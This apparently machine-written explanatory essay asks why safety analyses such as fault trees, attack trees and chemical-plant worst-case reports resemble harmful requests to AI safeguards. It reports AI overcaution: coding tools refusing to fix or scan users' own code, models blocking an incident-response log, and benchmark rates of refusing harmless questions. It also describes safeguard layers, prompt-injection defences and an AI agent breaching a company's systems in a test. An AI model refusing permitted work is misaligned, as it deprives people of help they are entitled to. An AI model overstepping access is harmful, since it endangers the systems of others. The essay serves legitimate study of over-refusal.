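# Why safety engineering language resembles harmful intent to AI safeguards

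## What safety analysis does and what AI safeguards do

AI safeguards are measures that developers build to stop or limit the use of a model for cyberattacks, weapons and other serious harm. They also stop some of the people who work to prevent that harm, because safety engineers and security staff have to describe in detail how things go wrong, and safeguards react to detailed descriptions of harm.

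In July 2026, AI safeguards interfered with a security investigation at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its internal systems over a weekend, collected passwords and access keys, and moved from one group of machines to the next, leaving more than 17,000 recorded events. The security team wanted a language model to work out from these records what the intruder had touched. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because an attack log consists largely of attack commands and malicious code. The team then ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and did in hours what would usually take days.

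This is the company's own account. Hugging Face did not name the providers, so outsiders cannot tell which safeguard its requests triggered or how the team had worded them. The company also has a stake in the matter because its business rests on openly available models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that in the middle of an incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads", as Forlini reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, cited the case as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face concluded more narrowly that defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack, and added that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

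Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the intruder had been its own models, which it was running in an internal test to measure the danger of their hacking ability, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

Most cases are much smaller. *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an angry blog post by an engineer who writes as techtipsy, describes asking Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI developer Anthropic, to look for easy security improvements in a product the engineer was building. The tool found an oversight that one line of code would fix, and the engineer accepted the suggestion, but a safeguard then halted the work. The post gives only the engineer's side, but the complaint is easy to follow: the tool found a security problem in the engineer's own product and then refused to fix it.

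### How engineers study failure

Engineers developed systematic methods for analyzing disasters long before language models existed. In the broadest of these, probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the ways a system can fail, estimate how likely each is, and add up the risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees US reactors, reduces the method to three questions: what can go wrong, how often, and with what consequences?

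The procedure in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* begins with the outcome to avoid, which for a reactor is damage to the fuel in the core. Analysts then list the events that could start a chain of failures leading to that damage, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water, and estimate how often each one happens. For each starting event, they look for the combinations of further failures that would result in core damage. If the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that chain damages the core once in 100,000 years. Analysts calculate the frequency of every chain and add up the frequencies of those with the same outcome.

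The analysis uses a description of the plant, failure rates and estimates of human error to produce a set of possible outcomes, each with a range of likely frequencies. A basic assessment estimates only how often the core might be damaged. A fuller one also estimates how much radioactive material would escape and how fast, and the fullest adds the resulting illness and economic loss. The uncertainty grows at each step, since nobody knows the wind direction in advance.

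The method grew up in the nuclear and aerospace industries of the mid-twentieth century. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the landmark. A calculation early in the Apollo programme found an unacceptably low chance of sending astronauts to the moon and bringing them home. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, write that this result discouraged NASA from making such calculations until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

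Much of the detailed work in such an assessment uses fault trees. A fault tree is a diagram that links an accident to the combinations of failures that would cause it. The analyst starts with one unwanted event, the "top event", and asks what could directly cause it, then asks the same about each cause until reaching failures simple enough to have data on, such as a valve that sticks. The levels are connected by OR gates, where any one of the causes below is enough, and AND gates, where all of them have to occur together.

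The finished tree lists the smallest sets of failures that are enough to cause the accident. If the analyst has probabilities for the individual failures, the tree also gives the probability of the accident and a ranking of the causes. The ranking is often the most useful part because managers can use it to decide where spending will reduce risk and where they can safely stop. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that often only 10 to 20 percent of the basic failures contribute significantly to the probability of the accident.

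H.A. Watson of Bell Telephone Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in the early 1960s to help the US Air Force find flaws in the launch control system of its new Minuteman missile, according to EBSCO's *Fault tree analysis (FTA)*. Three trees covered the whole missile, each starting from a single unwanted event, such as an inadvertent launch or an accidental ignition of the motor. Jackson and colleagues credit the nuclear industry with the method, but the missile work came before the 1975 reactor study, which was the first large-scale use.

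Stamatelatos and colleagues explain that safety analysis starts from the catastrophe, rather than from how the system should work, because people agree on failure far more easily than on success. Buyers can argue for years about whether an aircraft flies far enough or carries enough, but nobody disputes that a crash is a failure. There are also, in practice, fewer ways to fail than to succeed, so the analyst has less to draw.

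### A flooded basement

A small example shows the method at work, with invented numbers. A house has two electric pumps in the basement, and either one can keep the water out during a storm. The basement floods if the power fails, or if both pumps fail:

- Basement floods in a storm (OR)
  - Power fails: 0.01
  - Both pumps fail (AND): 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025
    - Pump A fails: 0.05
    - Pump B fails: 0.05

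The basement stays dry only if the power holds (probability 0.99) and at least one pump works (probability 0.9975). The risk of a flood is therefore 1 − (0.99 × 0.9975), or about 0.0125, which is one storm in eighty.

The power supply accounts for about four fifths of that risk, even though each pump is five times as likely to fail, because the pumps back each other up and nothing backs up the power. A backup battery is therefore a better purchase than a third pump. A battery that works nine times out of ten would lower the risk to about 0.0035, while a third pump would lower it only to about 0.0101.

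This analysis assumes that the pumps fail independently, but real pumps may not. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that identical parts can share a weakness, such as a manufacturing defect, that makes them all fail together. If debris clogs both pumps at once in one storm in a hundred, the risk of a flood rises to about 0.022 and the power supply's share of that risk drops below half. A screen to keep out the debris then becomes about as good a purchase as the battery, while a third pump of the same kind would barely help because debris could clog it too.

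The engineer can also invert the tree to get a "success tree", which lists what has to work to keep the basement dry. Here that is the power and either pump A or pump B. The engineer derives this plan for keeping the basement dry directly from the list of ways to flood it.

Failure mode and effects analysis approaches the same basement from the other end. It is a table that takes each component in turn and records how it can fail, what follows and what prevents it. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) classes it as a "bottom-up" method, because it starts with the parts and works up to the consequences. A list of components goes in, and a completed table comes out:

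| Component | How it can fail | What follows | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Outage during the storm | Both pumps stop and the basement floods | Backup battery |
| Pump A | Motor seizes | Pump B keeps the water out | Test run before the storm season |
| Pump B | Float switch sticks | Pump A keeps the water out | Yearly cleaning |

The table considers each pump's failure separately, so neither pump looks very dangerous. Only the fault tree shows both failing together, which is a good reason to use both methods. NASA relied on tables like this during the long period when it stopped using probabilities.

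Fault trees and failure tables mostly concern accidents, while red-teaming deals with people who want the system to fail. Red-teaming means attacking a working system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red" team plays the enemy. The result is a list of weaknesses for the owner to repair, preferably with a demonstration of each. The exercise is useful only if it closely imitates a real attack. Anthropic, in an account of the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, describes the techniques involved as "designed to emulate malicious activity". On that account, the legitimacy of the work depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation.

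### The safeguards around a model

Engineers and security staff now use language models for much of this work. Since 2024, for instance, researchers have had models draft fault trees and failure tables for cars and industrial plants. Several kinds of safeguard operate between the request and the answer. Anthropic uses four on Claude Fable 5, which give a reasonable idea of what a user may encounter.

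Trained refusal is a model's habit of declining some requests, learned from examples during training. The forum post *Agent subagent triggered false refusal for "vulnerability scanning"* seems to describe a case in Google's programming tool Antigravity. A user asked the tool to check their own website code for bugs and security issues. The AI agent given the task quit at once and wrote that its safety guidelines prohibited it from looking for vulnerabilities in "concrete targets". The refusal was in the model's own words, so it probably came from the model's training or from Google's standing instructions rather than from a separate filter.

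That separate filter is a set of safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests or answers, score them, and block those that score as harmful. On the Fable models, they check every request and can also cut off an answer partway through. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed, such as a defender's attack log, can set off a block. After most blocks, the request passes to a less capable model (this is called fallback), and the user sees a notice of the switch.

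Offline monitoring, Anthropic's term for reviewing logs after the model has answered, comes too late to stop an individual harmful reply, but it can reveal a pattern across many requests and lead the company to close an account. Delangue was also referring to this when he complained to Forlini that defenders risk having their accounts flagged in the middle of an incident.

Access limits determine who may use a model, or who may use it with looser safeguards. Anthropic, for example, runs a programme in which people with a legitimate defensive purpose can apply for fewer cybersecurity blocks on some of its models. techtipsy read the terms and was put off by having to submit an identity document and wait several business days for a possible refusal.

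Any of these layers can block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). Hugging Face's blocked logs look like a clear false positive. They would count as one under Anthropic's published rules, which list log analysis and incident response among the uses that its classifiers are not meant to block. It is unknown whether the providers that Hugging Face tried had the same rule.

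The arithmetic from the basement example also applies to layers of safeguards. A harmful request succeeds only if every layer misses it (an AND gate), while a harmless request fails if any layer blocks it (an OR gate). Suppose that trained refusal and a classifier each miss one harmful request in ten and wrongly block one harmless request in fifty. If their errors are independent, only one harmful request in a hundred gets past both, but nearly four harmless requests in a hundred are blocked by at least one. Adding a layer therefore reduces false negatives but increases false positives. As with the pumps, assuming independence is optimistic, because two layers that react to the same alarming words will tend to miss the same attacks and block the same engineers.

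Counting errors this way assumes that each request is either harmful or harmless, but the text of a security request often isn't enough to tell which. Knowledge or help is dual-use when it serves both protection and attack. Anthropic gives the example of scanning code for vulnerabilities, which defenders do to repair them and attackers do to get in. It holds that all security capabilities are dual-use to some extent, but differ in how much they help each side. Ransomware helps attackers a great deal and defenders very little, while fixing a known flaw is almost entirely defensive. Analysing Hugging Face's log falls somewhere in between. The security team needed to know which access keys the intruder had taken so it could cancel them. A thief with a copy of the log could ask the same question, word for word, to learn which keys to try.

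## Why a plan to prevent harm reads like a plan to cause it

The fault tree for the flooded basement is dual-use, like Hugging Face's attack log. The owner learned from it to back up the power supply before buying a third pump. A saboteur with the same diagram would learn that cutting the power floods the basement and that jamming a single pump does not. Milder terms, such as "loss of supply" for the power cut and "undesired water level" for the flood, would not change what either of them could learn from the diagram.

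The same goes for the smallest sets of failures in the tree, which are the loss of power alone or the loss of both pumps together. These are the combinations the owner wants to prevent, and they are also the shortest lists of things the saboteur would have to break.

### From fault trees to attack trees

Security specialists use almost the same diagram to describe attacks. Bruce Schneier (1999) explained the method in *Attack Trees* with the example of a safe. The attacker's goal, an open safe, is at the top. Below it are the ways to open it: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for someone to install it badly. Any one of these is enough, so they are joined by an OR. Overhearing the combination is an AND, because the thief has to listen in on the owner and also get the owner to say the combination aloud.

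An attack tree usually has costs where a fault tree has probabilities. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, since a sensible attacker would choose that one, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the safe's combination. If the owner pays that person so well that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cheapest such attack rises only to $60,000, the cost of threatening that person instead.

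The weak point in the basement can change when the threat is a saboteur instead of chance. Suppose that cutting the power would cost a saboteur $500, because the line runs along a busy street, and that jamming each of the two pumps would cost $100. The pumps are now the weak point, at $200 for both, although the fault tree put most of the risk on the power supply. Adding a third pump would make it twenty times less likely that all the pumps fail by chance, but would raise the saboteur's cost by only $100. The fault tree's ranking is therefore only a first guess at what a saboteur should attack, though its list of what depends on what still applies unchanged.

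Researchers have long noted that fault trees and attack trees look alike. The survey *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) describes them as sharing the same gates, with component failures at the bottom of one and attack steps at the bottom of the other. *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022) adds that the literature has often treated them alike. In 2003, Brooke and Paige used fault trees directly to analyse the security of computer systems. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) describes a completed tree of this kind as an "attack handbook", though its purpose is to help protect the system. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) combined failures, attacks and defences in one kind of diagram.

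### What could tell the two apart

Even if the subject matter is the same, a protective text might differ from a harmful one in other ways. The most obvious candidates are these:

| Signal | Is it in the text? | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Yes | Both sides have to name the same failures and weapons |
| Level of detail | Yes | Testing a defence can take as much detail as an attack |
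| Countermeasures | Yes, if the writer includes them | Attackers also want to know which defences they face |
| Stated purpose | Only as a claim | An attacker can claim the same purpose |
| Who is asking | No | Someone has to check it outside the text |

A safeguard that sees only a request can use the first three, plus a statement of purpose that it cannot verify. There is a good case that this is often enough, because a finished hazard analysis doesn't look much like a plan of attack. It includes probabilities, but a saboteur who plans to jam a pump doesn't need to know how likely it is to seize by itself. It records what prevents each failure. It also covers the whole system, because a single cause that the engineer overlooks can flood the basement, while an attacker needs only one way in.

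Hazard analyses also tend to leave out the practical detail an attacker would need. The engineer ends a branch at "Pump A fails" and doesn't need to work out how to make the pump fail. A safeguard that detected these features could allow much safety engineering through without checking who wrote it.

This argument holds up best for accidents and worst for security. Brooke and Paige found it difficult to assign useful probabilities to events in computer security, so a defender's tree may not include any. Attackers can also take a view of the whole system. Schneier says to think of every attack on each goal and then have someone else add more, and an attacker looking for the cheapest route would want the same list. All these features are also easy to imitate, so if a safeguard were more lenient toward requests that had them, attackers would soon add them to their own.

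Some protective work also needs the dangerous detail. Schneier expects analysts to research the value of each step, and it is hard to know what an attack would cost without knowing how to carry it out. A red team has to demonstrate the weakness it reports. Hugging Face's team could not have removed the attack commands from its log, because it needed to understand them.

People also seldom give a model the finished document. An engineer filling in a failure table may ask only how a float switch can stick. The probabilities, the countermeasures and the rest of the system are in a spreadsheet that the engineer doesn't include.

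### Worst-case scenarios for chemical plants

The US government faced this problem in the late 1990s with safety documents it had required. After a chemical release in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress later ordered American plants with large amounts of extremely hazardous chemicals to file risk management plans, and about 15,000 did. Each plan includes an "off-site consequence analysis", which estimates how an accident would affect the plant's neighbours. For the worst case, the plant assumes that the vessel or pipe holding the most chemical releases its contents. It then reports how far the chemical would spread, how many people live within that distance, and which schools and other places are there.

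The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted the public to read these plans because it had left plants some freedom in how they prevented accidents and relied partly on public scrutiny to keep them careful. It therefore considered posting the plans on the Internet. The FBI and other agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search them anonymously for targets. The EPA agreed to withhold the consequence analyses, but freedom-of-information law might still have forced it to release them in electronic form.

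Congress closed that route in August 1999 with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*. The act exempted the analyses from freedom-of-information requests for at least a year, during which the government had to assess the danger of posting them and the benefit of disclosing them, then write a permanent rule. Officials who wilfully released the analyses faced criminal fines of up to $1 million for a year's violations.

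The Department of Justice examined the danger in its *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000). *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act*, a rule proposed by the EPA and the Department of Justice in April 2000, summarised the findings. The department considered the figures on consequences the most dangerous, because an attacker could use them to compare plants and pick the one where a release would do the most damage. It was less worried about details of the release itself, such as the chemical, the quantity and the part that fails, and least worried about information on the plants' safety systems, partly because much of it was already public.

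This ranking suggests that dangerous text can be hard to recognise by how it reads. The department ranked a count of residents and a list of nearby schools above the description of how the chemical would escape, though neither contains violent words or instructions. But the low ranking of safety systems gives some support to the idea that countermeasures mark the more innocent part of a document.

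EPA assessed the benefits of disclosure in its *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure* (2000). It saw value in letting people compare plants, which had worried the Department of Justice, because residents can judge the hazard from a local plant only if they can compare it with others. Between mid-1994 and mid-1999, the plants reported about 1,900 serious accidents, which killed 33 people and injured 8,300. EPA also had some evidence that publicity works. After the government began publishing factories' toxic emissions, reported emissions fell by 43 percent while industrial production rose by 28 percent, although EPA acknowledged that other causes had contributed.

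EPA's consequence analyses are official safety documents, but they don't estimate how likely the accident is. A safeguard that looked for probabilities to identify protective documents would miss them.

The Department of Justice and EPA answered critics of the proposal in their final rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000). Some critics said that the analyses were not a roadmap for terrorists. The agencies agreed that the analyses were not a manual, but replied that they still supplied useful pieces of a plan. Another critic pointed out that baseball schedules and stadium seating capacities would also help a terrorist estimate casualties. The agencies replied that a chemical plant, unlike a stadium, can itself become a weapon, and that the analyses gave much more information than a head count. This is a difference of degree,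 and the critic was right that usefulness to an attacker is too broad a test on its own.

The objection hardest to answer was that accidents were killing people every year, while nobody had yet deliberately caused a chemical release at an American plant. The agencies pointed to two recent plots that police had stopped. They argued that a deliberate release could be far worse than an accident, and that publication would create that danger immediately but reduce accidents only slowly. They admitted that they lacked the data to estimate how many lives would be saved or lost with or without publication.

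The government left the analyses unchanged and restricted access to them. Its April proposal called for at least 50 reading rooms around the country, where visitors would show official identification. They could read the analyses for up to ten plants a month and take notes, but not copies. The final rule, issued in August 2000, kept the most sensitive items off the Internet and put less sensitive ones online. The government relied mainly on who was asking, the one signal missing from the text. The agencies reasoned that criminals prefer not to show identification, though showing it does not prove good intentions.

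The restrictions also discouraged local officials, whom Congress had meant to help. The act let them see the analyses and share the information in them, but not the documents themselves. EPA found that many officials would not obtain the analyses because they feared disclosing something by accident, although the act punished only wilful disclosure.

The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026, under *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000), but there is little evidence on whether it was needed. In February that year, EPA wrote in its proposed *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) that it knew of no new data linking the release of sensitive plan information to attacks. It also cited an incident database that contains no terrorist attack on North American process plants after the 1970s. Because the government never posted the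 most sensitive data, the absence of attacks could mean either that secrecy worked or that it was unnecessary.

The dispute is now over the rest of the plans, which the act did not restrict. The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters' *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025) says that EPA put this information online in March 2024 and later removed it, and the coalition maintains that online access saves lives. The Heritage Foundation's *EPA's Proposed Rule Change Will Put National Security at Risk* objects that EPA would be publishing a database of vulnerabilities while the main federal programme for chemical security has lapsed. Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* explains that EPA's 2026 proposal would make the online tool permanent but remove the map and allow searches only by county or plant name. These limits would make it harder for both residents and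 attackers to compare plants.

### Using words and mentioning them

Unlike the chemical plants' figures, which are dangerous because of the facts in them, other language does harm because of what the speaker means by it. In such cases it is easier to say how protective text differs from harmful text. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" only mentions it. Similarly, a person who writes that an ethnic group is greedy uses a slander, while a person who writes that the slander goes back to medieval stereotypes mentions it in order to refute it.

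Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether language models could make this distinction. They took pairs of texts in which one person wrote something hateful or false and another answered it. The answers often repeated the original's wording. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest shared stretch averaged more than three words. The researchers first asked models whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. They then asked models and several older filters whether the text was itself hate speech or misinformation.

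GPT-4, the best model tested, misclassified mention as use in 20 percent of the answers to hate speech and 23 percent of the answers to misinformation. On the second task, it labelled 9 percent of the answers to hate speech as hateful and 10 percent of the answers to misinformation as misinformation. One older fake-news detector flagged 98 percent of the corrections. GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 16 percent of the answers whose mentions it had misclassified, compared with 5 percent of those it had classified correctly.

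The errors correlated with surface features of the text. Corrections that contained words such as "vaccine" and "mRNA" were more likely to trigger a false alarm, and those that contained a blunt rejection such as "fake" or "lies" were less likely to. Quotation marks, the standard sign that a writer is only mentioning something, also made false alarms more likely. GPT-4 flagged 25 percent of the corrections that contained them and 10 percent of those that did not. The researchers had expected this, because people tend to put the most offensive language in quotation marks to distance themselves from it. The gap for hate speech was similar but narrowly missed statistical significance.

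Gligorić and colleagues reduced GPT-4's false alarms by giving it a definition of the distinction and some examples, and telling it to reason step by step before answering. The false alarm rate fell from 9 to under 2 percent for hate speech and from 10 to 4 percent for misinformation. The detection rate also fell slightly, from 80 to 78 percent for hate speech and from 92 to 90 percent for misinformation. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so these rates are out of date. But the experiment shows that at least some of the false alarms came from misreading the text, which developers can correct without knowing who wrote it.

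Safety engineers and security staff often mention harmful material without using it. Hugging Face's team submitted the intruder's commands for analysis, not to run them, and a safeguard that recognised this would have had a reason to let the request through. But the distinction between mentioning and using offers less protection here than it does with hate speech. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can mention harmful language to disguise their intent. A quoted attack command also still works if someone copies and runs it, whereas a slander loses most of its force when someone quotes it to refute it.

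## How a model trained to refuse learns the wording of harm

Particular words caused some of the mistakes made by the hate-speech filters that Gligorić and colleagues tested. Models trained to refuse have a similar weakness, which begins with the examples developers use to train them.

### From examples to a boundary

A model that has only learned to predict text and follow instructions will help with most harmful requests. To change this, developers collect harmful requests, pair each one with a refusal, and train the model on the pairs. Each training step adjusts the model slightly to make the refusal a more likely reply to that request. Developers also include ordinary requests paired with helpful answers to keep the model useful.

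Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that this training minimises as a weighted sum:

α × (error on the refusals) + (1 − α) × (error on the helpful answers)

The error is large when the model gives the desired reply a low probability. If α is 1, the model learns only from refusals, and a lower α gives more weight to helpful answers.

Developers can also train the model with rewards. It writes its own replies, a rule checks whether each reply is harmful, and training makes the rewarded replies more likely. With either method, the model gets a desired reply or a score, but no explanation of what made the request harmful.

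A model can learn to refuse from relatively few examples. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on 20,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 harmful ones paired with refusals. Two of the models then refused more than 90 percent of harmful test requests, and the smallest refused more than 75 percent. But the refusal rate also rose above 20 percent for harmless requests that merely sounded harmful, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

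Both results have the same cause. A thousand examples cannot cover every harmful request, so the training is useful only if it carries over to similar requests. Lu and colleagues explain that training a model to refuse one request also makes it more likely to refuse others, roughly in proportion to their similarity to the first. "Similarity" here is a technical term for how strongly a training step on one request changes the model's reply to another.

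Lu and colleagues tracked this similarity during training, using 25 harmful requests, 25 that only sounded harmful and 25 ordinary ones. The requests that only sounded harmful stayed very similar to the harmful ones throughout, so every refusal example pushed both groups towards refusal. For part of training, the smallest model had about a 10 percent probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms.

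The model can fit its training examples without learning what makes a request harmful. Suppose the only harmful example asks how to flood a neighbour's basement by jamming the pumps, and all the harmless examples are about recipes and travel. The rule "refuse if the user wants to cause damage" fits these examples, but so does "refuse if the request is about pumps failing". Harmless examples about failing pumps would contradict the second rule. Without them, the model may refuse an engineer who asks how a float switch can stick.

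### Harmless questions with alarming words

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 harmless questions with the vocabulary of harmful ones, such as how to gut a fish or build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. They then changed a few words to create 200 harmful counterparts, so that killing a Python process became killing a person. They tested Meta's Llama 2 and a model from the French company Mistral, each with and without standing instructions to be safe, as well as GPT-4, and classified every reply by hand:

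| Model | Harmless questions fully refused | Harmless questions partly refused | Harmful questions fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with safety instructions | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 without them | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral with safety instructions | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| Mistral without them | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

Safety instructions increased both kinds of refusal. GPT-4 did well on both sets. More than half of its full refusals of harmless questions were about the private details of fictional characters.

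Röttger and colleagues attribute the errors to "lexical overfitting", meaning the models relied too heavily on certain words. If "killing" appears almost only in harmful training examples, a model may learn to refuse whenever it sees the word. This was a hypothesis, since Meta and Mistral had not published their training data. The test consisted of short English questions, and within a year the best models could answer nearly all of them.

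For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) produced harder questions automatically. One language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each as five harmless ones, and three other models voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts. The researchers selected about 1,000 that several leading models had refused and tested 32 models on them, along with about 600 harmful requests.

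Models that refused more of the harmful requests usually refused more of the harmless ones too. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. The first version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57 percent of the hard harmless prompts. The last version refused only 13 percent of them, but it also refused only 62 percent of the harmful requests.

Claude 3 Opus refused 91 percent of the hard prompts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model, refused 44 percent. These rates don't show how often the models refuse in everyday use, because the researchers chose prompts that models had refused.

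Cui and colleagues borrow OpenAI's example of a question a model should answer, in which a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The shopkeeper is doing a small-scale hazard analysis and cannot ask the question without mentioning the crime.

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made the prompts even harder by having one model write harmless requests that looked dangerous while an opposing model tried to judge whether they were. The researchers kept a request only if at least one of a group of models refused it. Human annotators then helped select a test set of 1,100 requests.

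Of the 29 models tested, some of the best known did poorly. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of the requests, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 88 percent. Larger models did not always do better. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) complied with 78 percent, compared with 56 percent for one with 405 billion.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote training examples that answer the harmless reading of a request and explain where the danger would begin. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, on 12,000 general examples, both with and without about 1,300 of their own. With the added examples, the model at least partly answered 99 percent of the harmless FalseReject requests, compared with 57 percent without them. It still handled at least 95 percent of the harmful requests safely in each of four safety tests.

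The correlation in OR-Bench therefore reflects how developers had trained their models up to then, and better training examples can help a model both refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones. But the same training raised the model's score on OR-Bench's hard prompts only from 45 to 65 percent, so some of the gain on FalseReject probably came from practising on prompts of the same style.

### What the training examples leave behind

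None of these tests could trace a refusal to the training data. Two studies from 2026 came closer by comparing models before and after a known kind of training.

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, such as a web page. Prompt injection is a different danger from a harmful request, but developers train some of the defences in a similar way, on examples labelled as attacks or as harmless. The researchers varied one feature at a time in prompts that contained no attack.

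Position in the prompt had the largest effect. When Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions into one prompt, a defended version of Llama 3 refused 6 percent of the first questions and 90 percent of the second. The undefended model refused 4 percent of the second. Across two base models and two defences, the refusal rate for the second question on this exam ranged from 34 to 90 percent. In the training data, attacks often came late in the prompt, and the models had apparently learned to reject whatever came last.

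Li and colleagues also tested 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. Retraining had a modest effect here, raising refusal rates by 5 to 12 percentage points over the undefended versions in three of the four models. The fourth retrained model refused none of the prompts.

The effect was much larger for two separate filters, which blocked these prompts at rates 40 and 49 percentage points higher than ordinary harmless text. Removing the suspicious words lowered those rates by 30 and 11 points, so the words account for most of the first filter's increase but less than a quarter of the second's.

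An attack log can have both features, because a defender often pastes its commands after the question. Li and colleagues did not test logs, but their results suggest that some defences against prompt injection would make a model less useful for reading logs.

To study refusals of harmful requests, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each example in a set of harmful training data and keep the rest. For example, a request for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for the steps to open the cabinet and retrieve them legally and securely. They call these harmless remainders "refusal triggers".

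They then trained a version of Llama 3 that at first refused only 4 percent of the triggers. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When helpful answers to general requests made up 80 percent of the training weight, it still refused 71 percent. The rate fell to 45 percent for paraphrases that kept little of the original detail, such as a request to discuss how to obtain documents safely from an office. The model thus refused less often as requests became less similar to the harmful examples, as Lu and colleagues' account predicts. In the filing-cabinet example, the word "legally" states a good purpose, but the request was so close to a harmful one that the word could do little to prevent a refusal.

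The next experiment tested whether harmless examples on the same subjects would help. Xue and colleagues trained the model on the refusals together with either about 22,000 general harmless examples or just 248 based on the triggers:

| Test | Before training | With general examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1% |
| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
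| Everyday requests refused | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

Training on the 248 matched examples prevented far more false refusals than training on 22,000 general ones, though the model let through slightly more harmful requests. The retrained model still refused more than the original on all four harmless tests, so these figures do not support Xue and colleagues' claim that their method reduces refusals to below the original level. It also refused most of the hard OR-Bench prompts, which are the ones closest to real harm.

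A model that refuses almost every school maths problem is also an extreme case. Lu and colleagues used a similar mix of general examples and refusals and found that their models remained generally capable, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

Training with rewards reduced the damage but did not remove it. With general examples, the reward-trained model refused no maths problems, perhaps because this method penalises a model for drifting far from its original behaviour. It still refused 98 percent of the hard OR-Bench prompts. With matched examples, that figure fell to 57 percent, about the same as in the table.

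### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

A model may refuse a harmless request because it mistakes it for a harmful one, but it may also refuse despite recognising the harmless context. In XSTest, Llama 2 usually recognised that a question was about a video game and refused it anyway.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a model represents whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and it tends to give similar lists to texts it treats alike. Researchers can compare these lists to see which requests the model groups together.

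*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compared the numbers a model computes at the end of the user's request with those it computes slightly later, after the formatting marks that chat software adds. At the end of the request, the numbers for harmless requests that the model went on to refuse resembled those for other harmless requests. After the formatting marks, they resembled those for harmful requests that the model had refused.

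The model might instead have changed its assessment of the harm between the two points, so the researchers asked it whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". They then strengthened one of the signals while the model read a harmless request. Strengthening the harmfulness signal changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Strengthening the refusal signal generally left the answer at "No", even though it made the model refuse the request when given it without the question. *HARC* (2026) later reported separate harmfulness and refusal signals in five model families.

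Some over-refusals may therefore happen even when the model does not judge the request harmful. This fits well with refusal triggers, since training could link a phrase directly to refusal without changing how the model interprets the phrase. If a model refuses to complete a fault tree, the engineer can't conclude that it mistook the tree for a sabotage plan.

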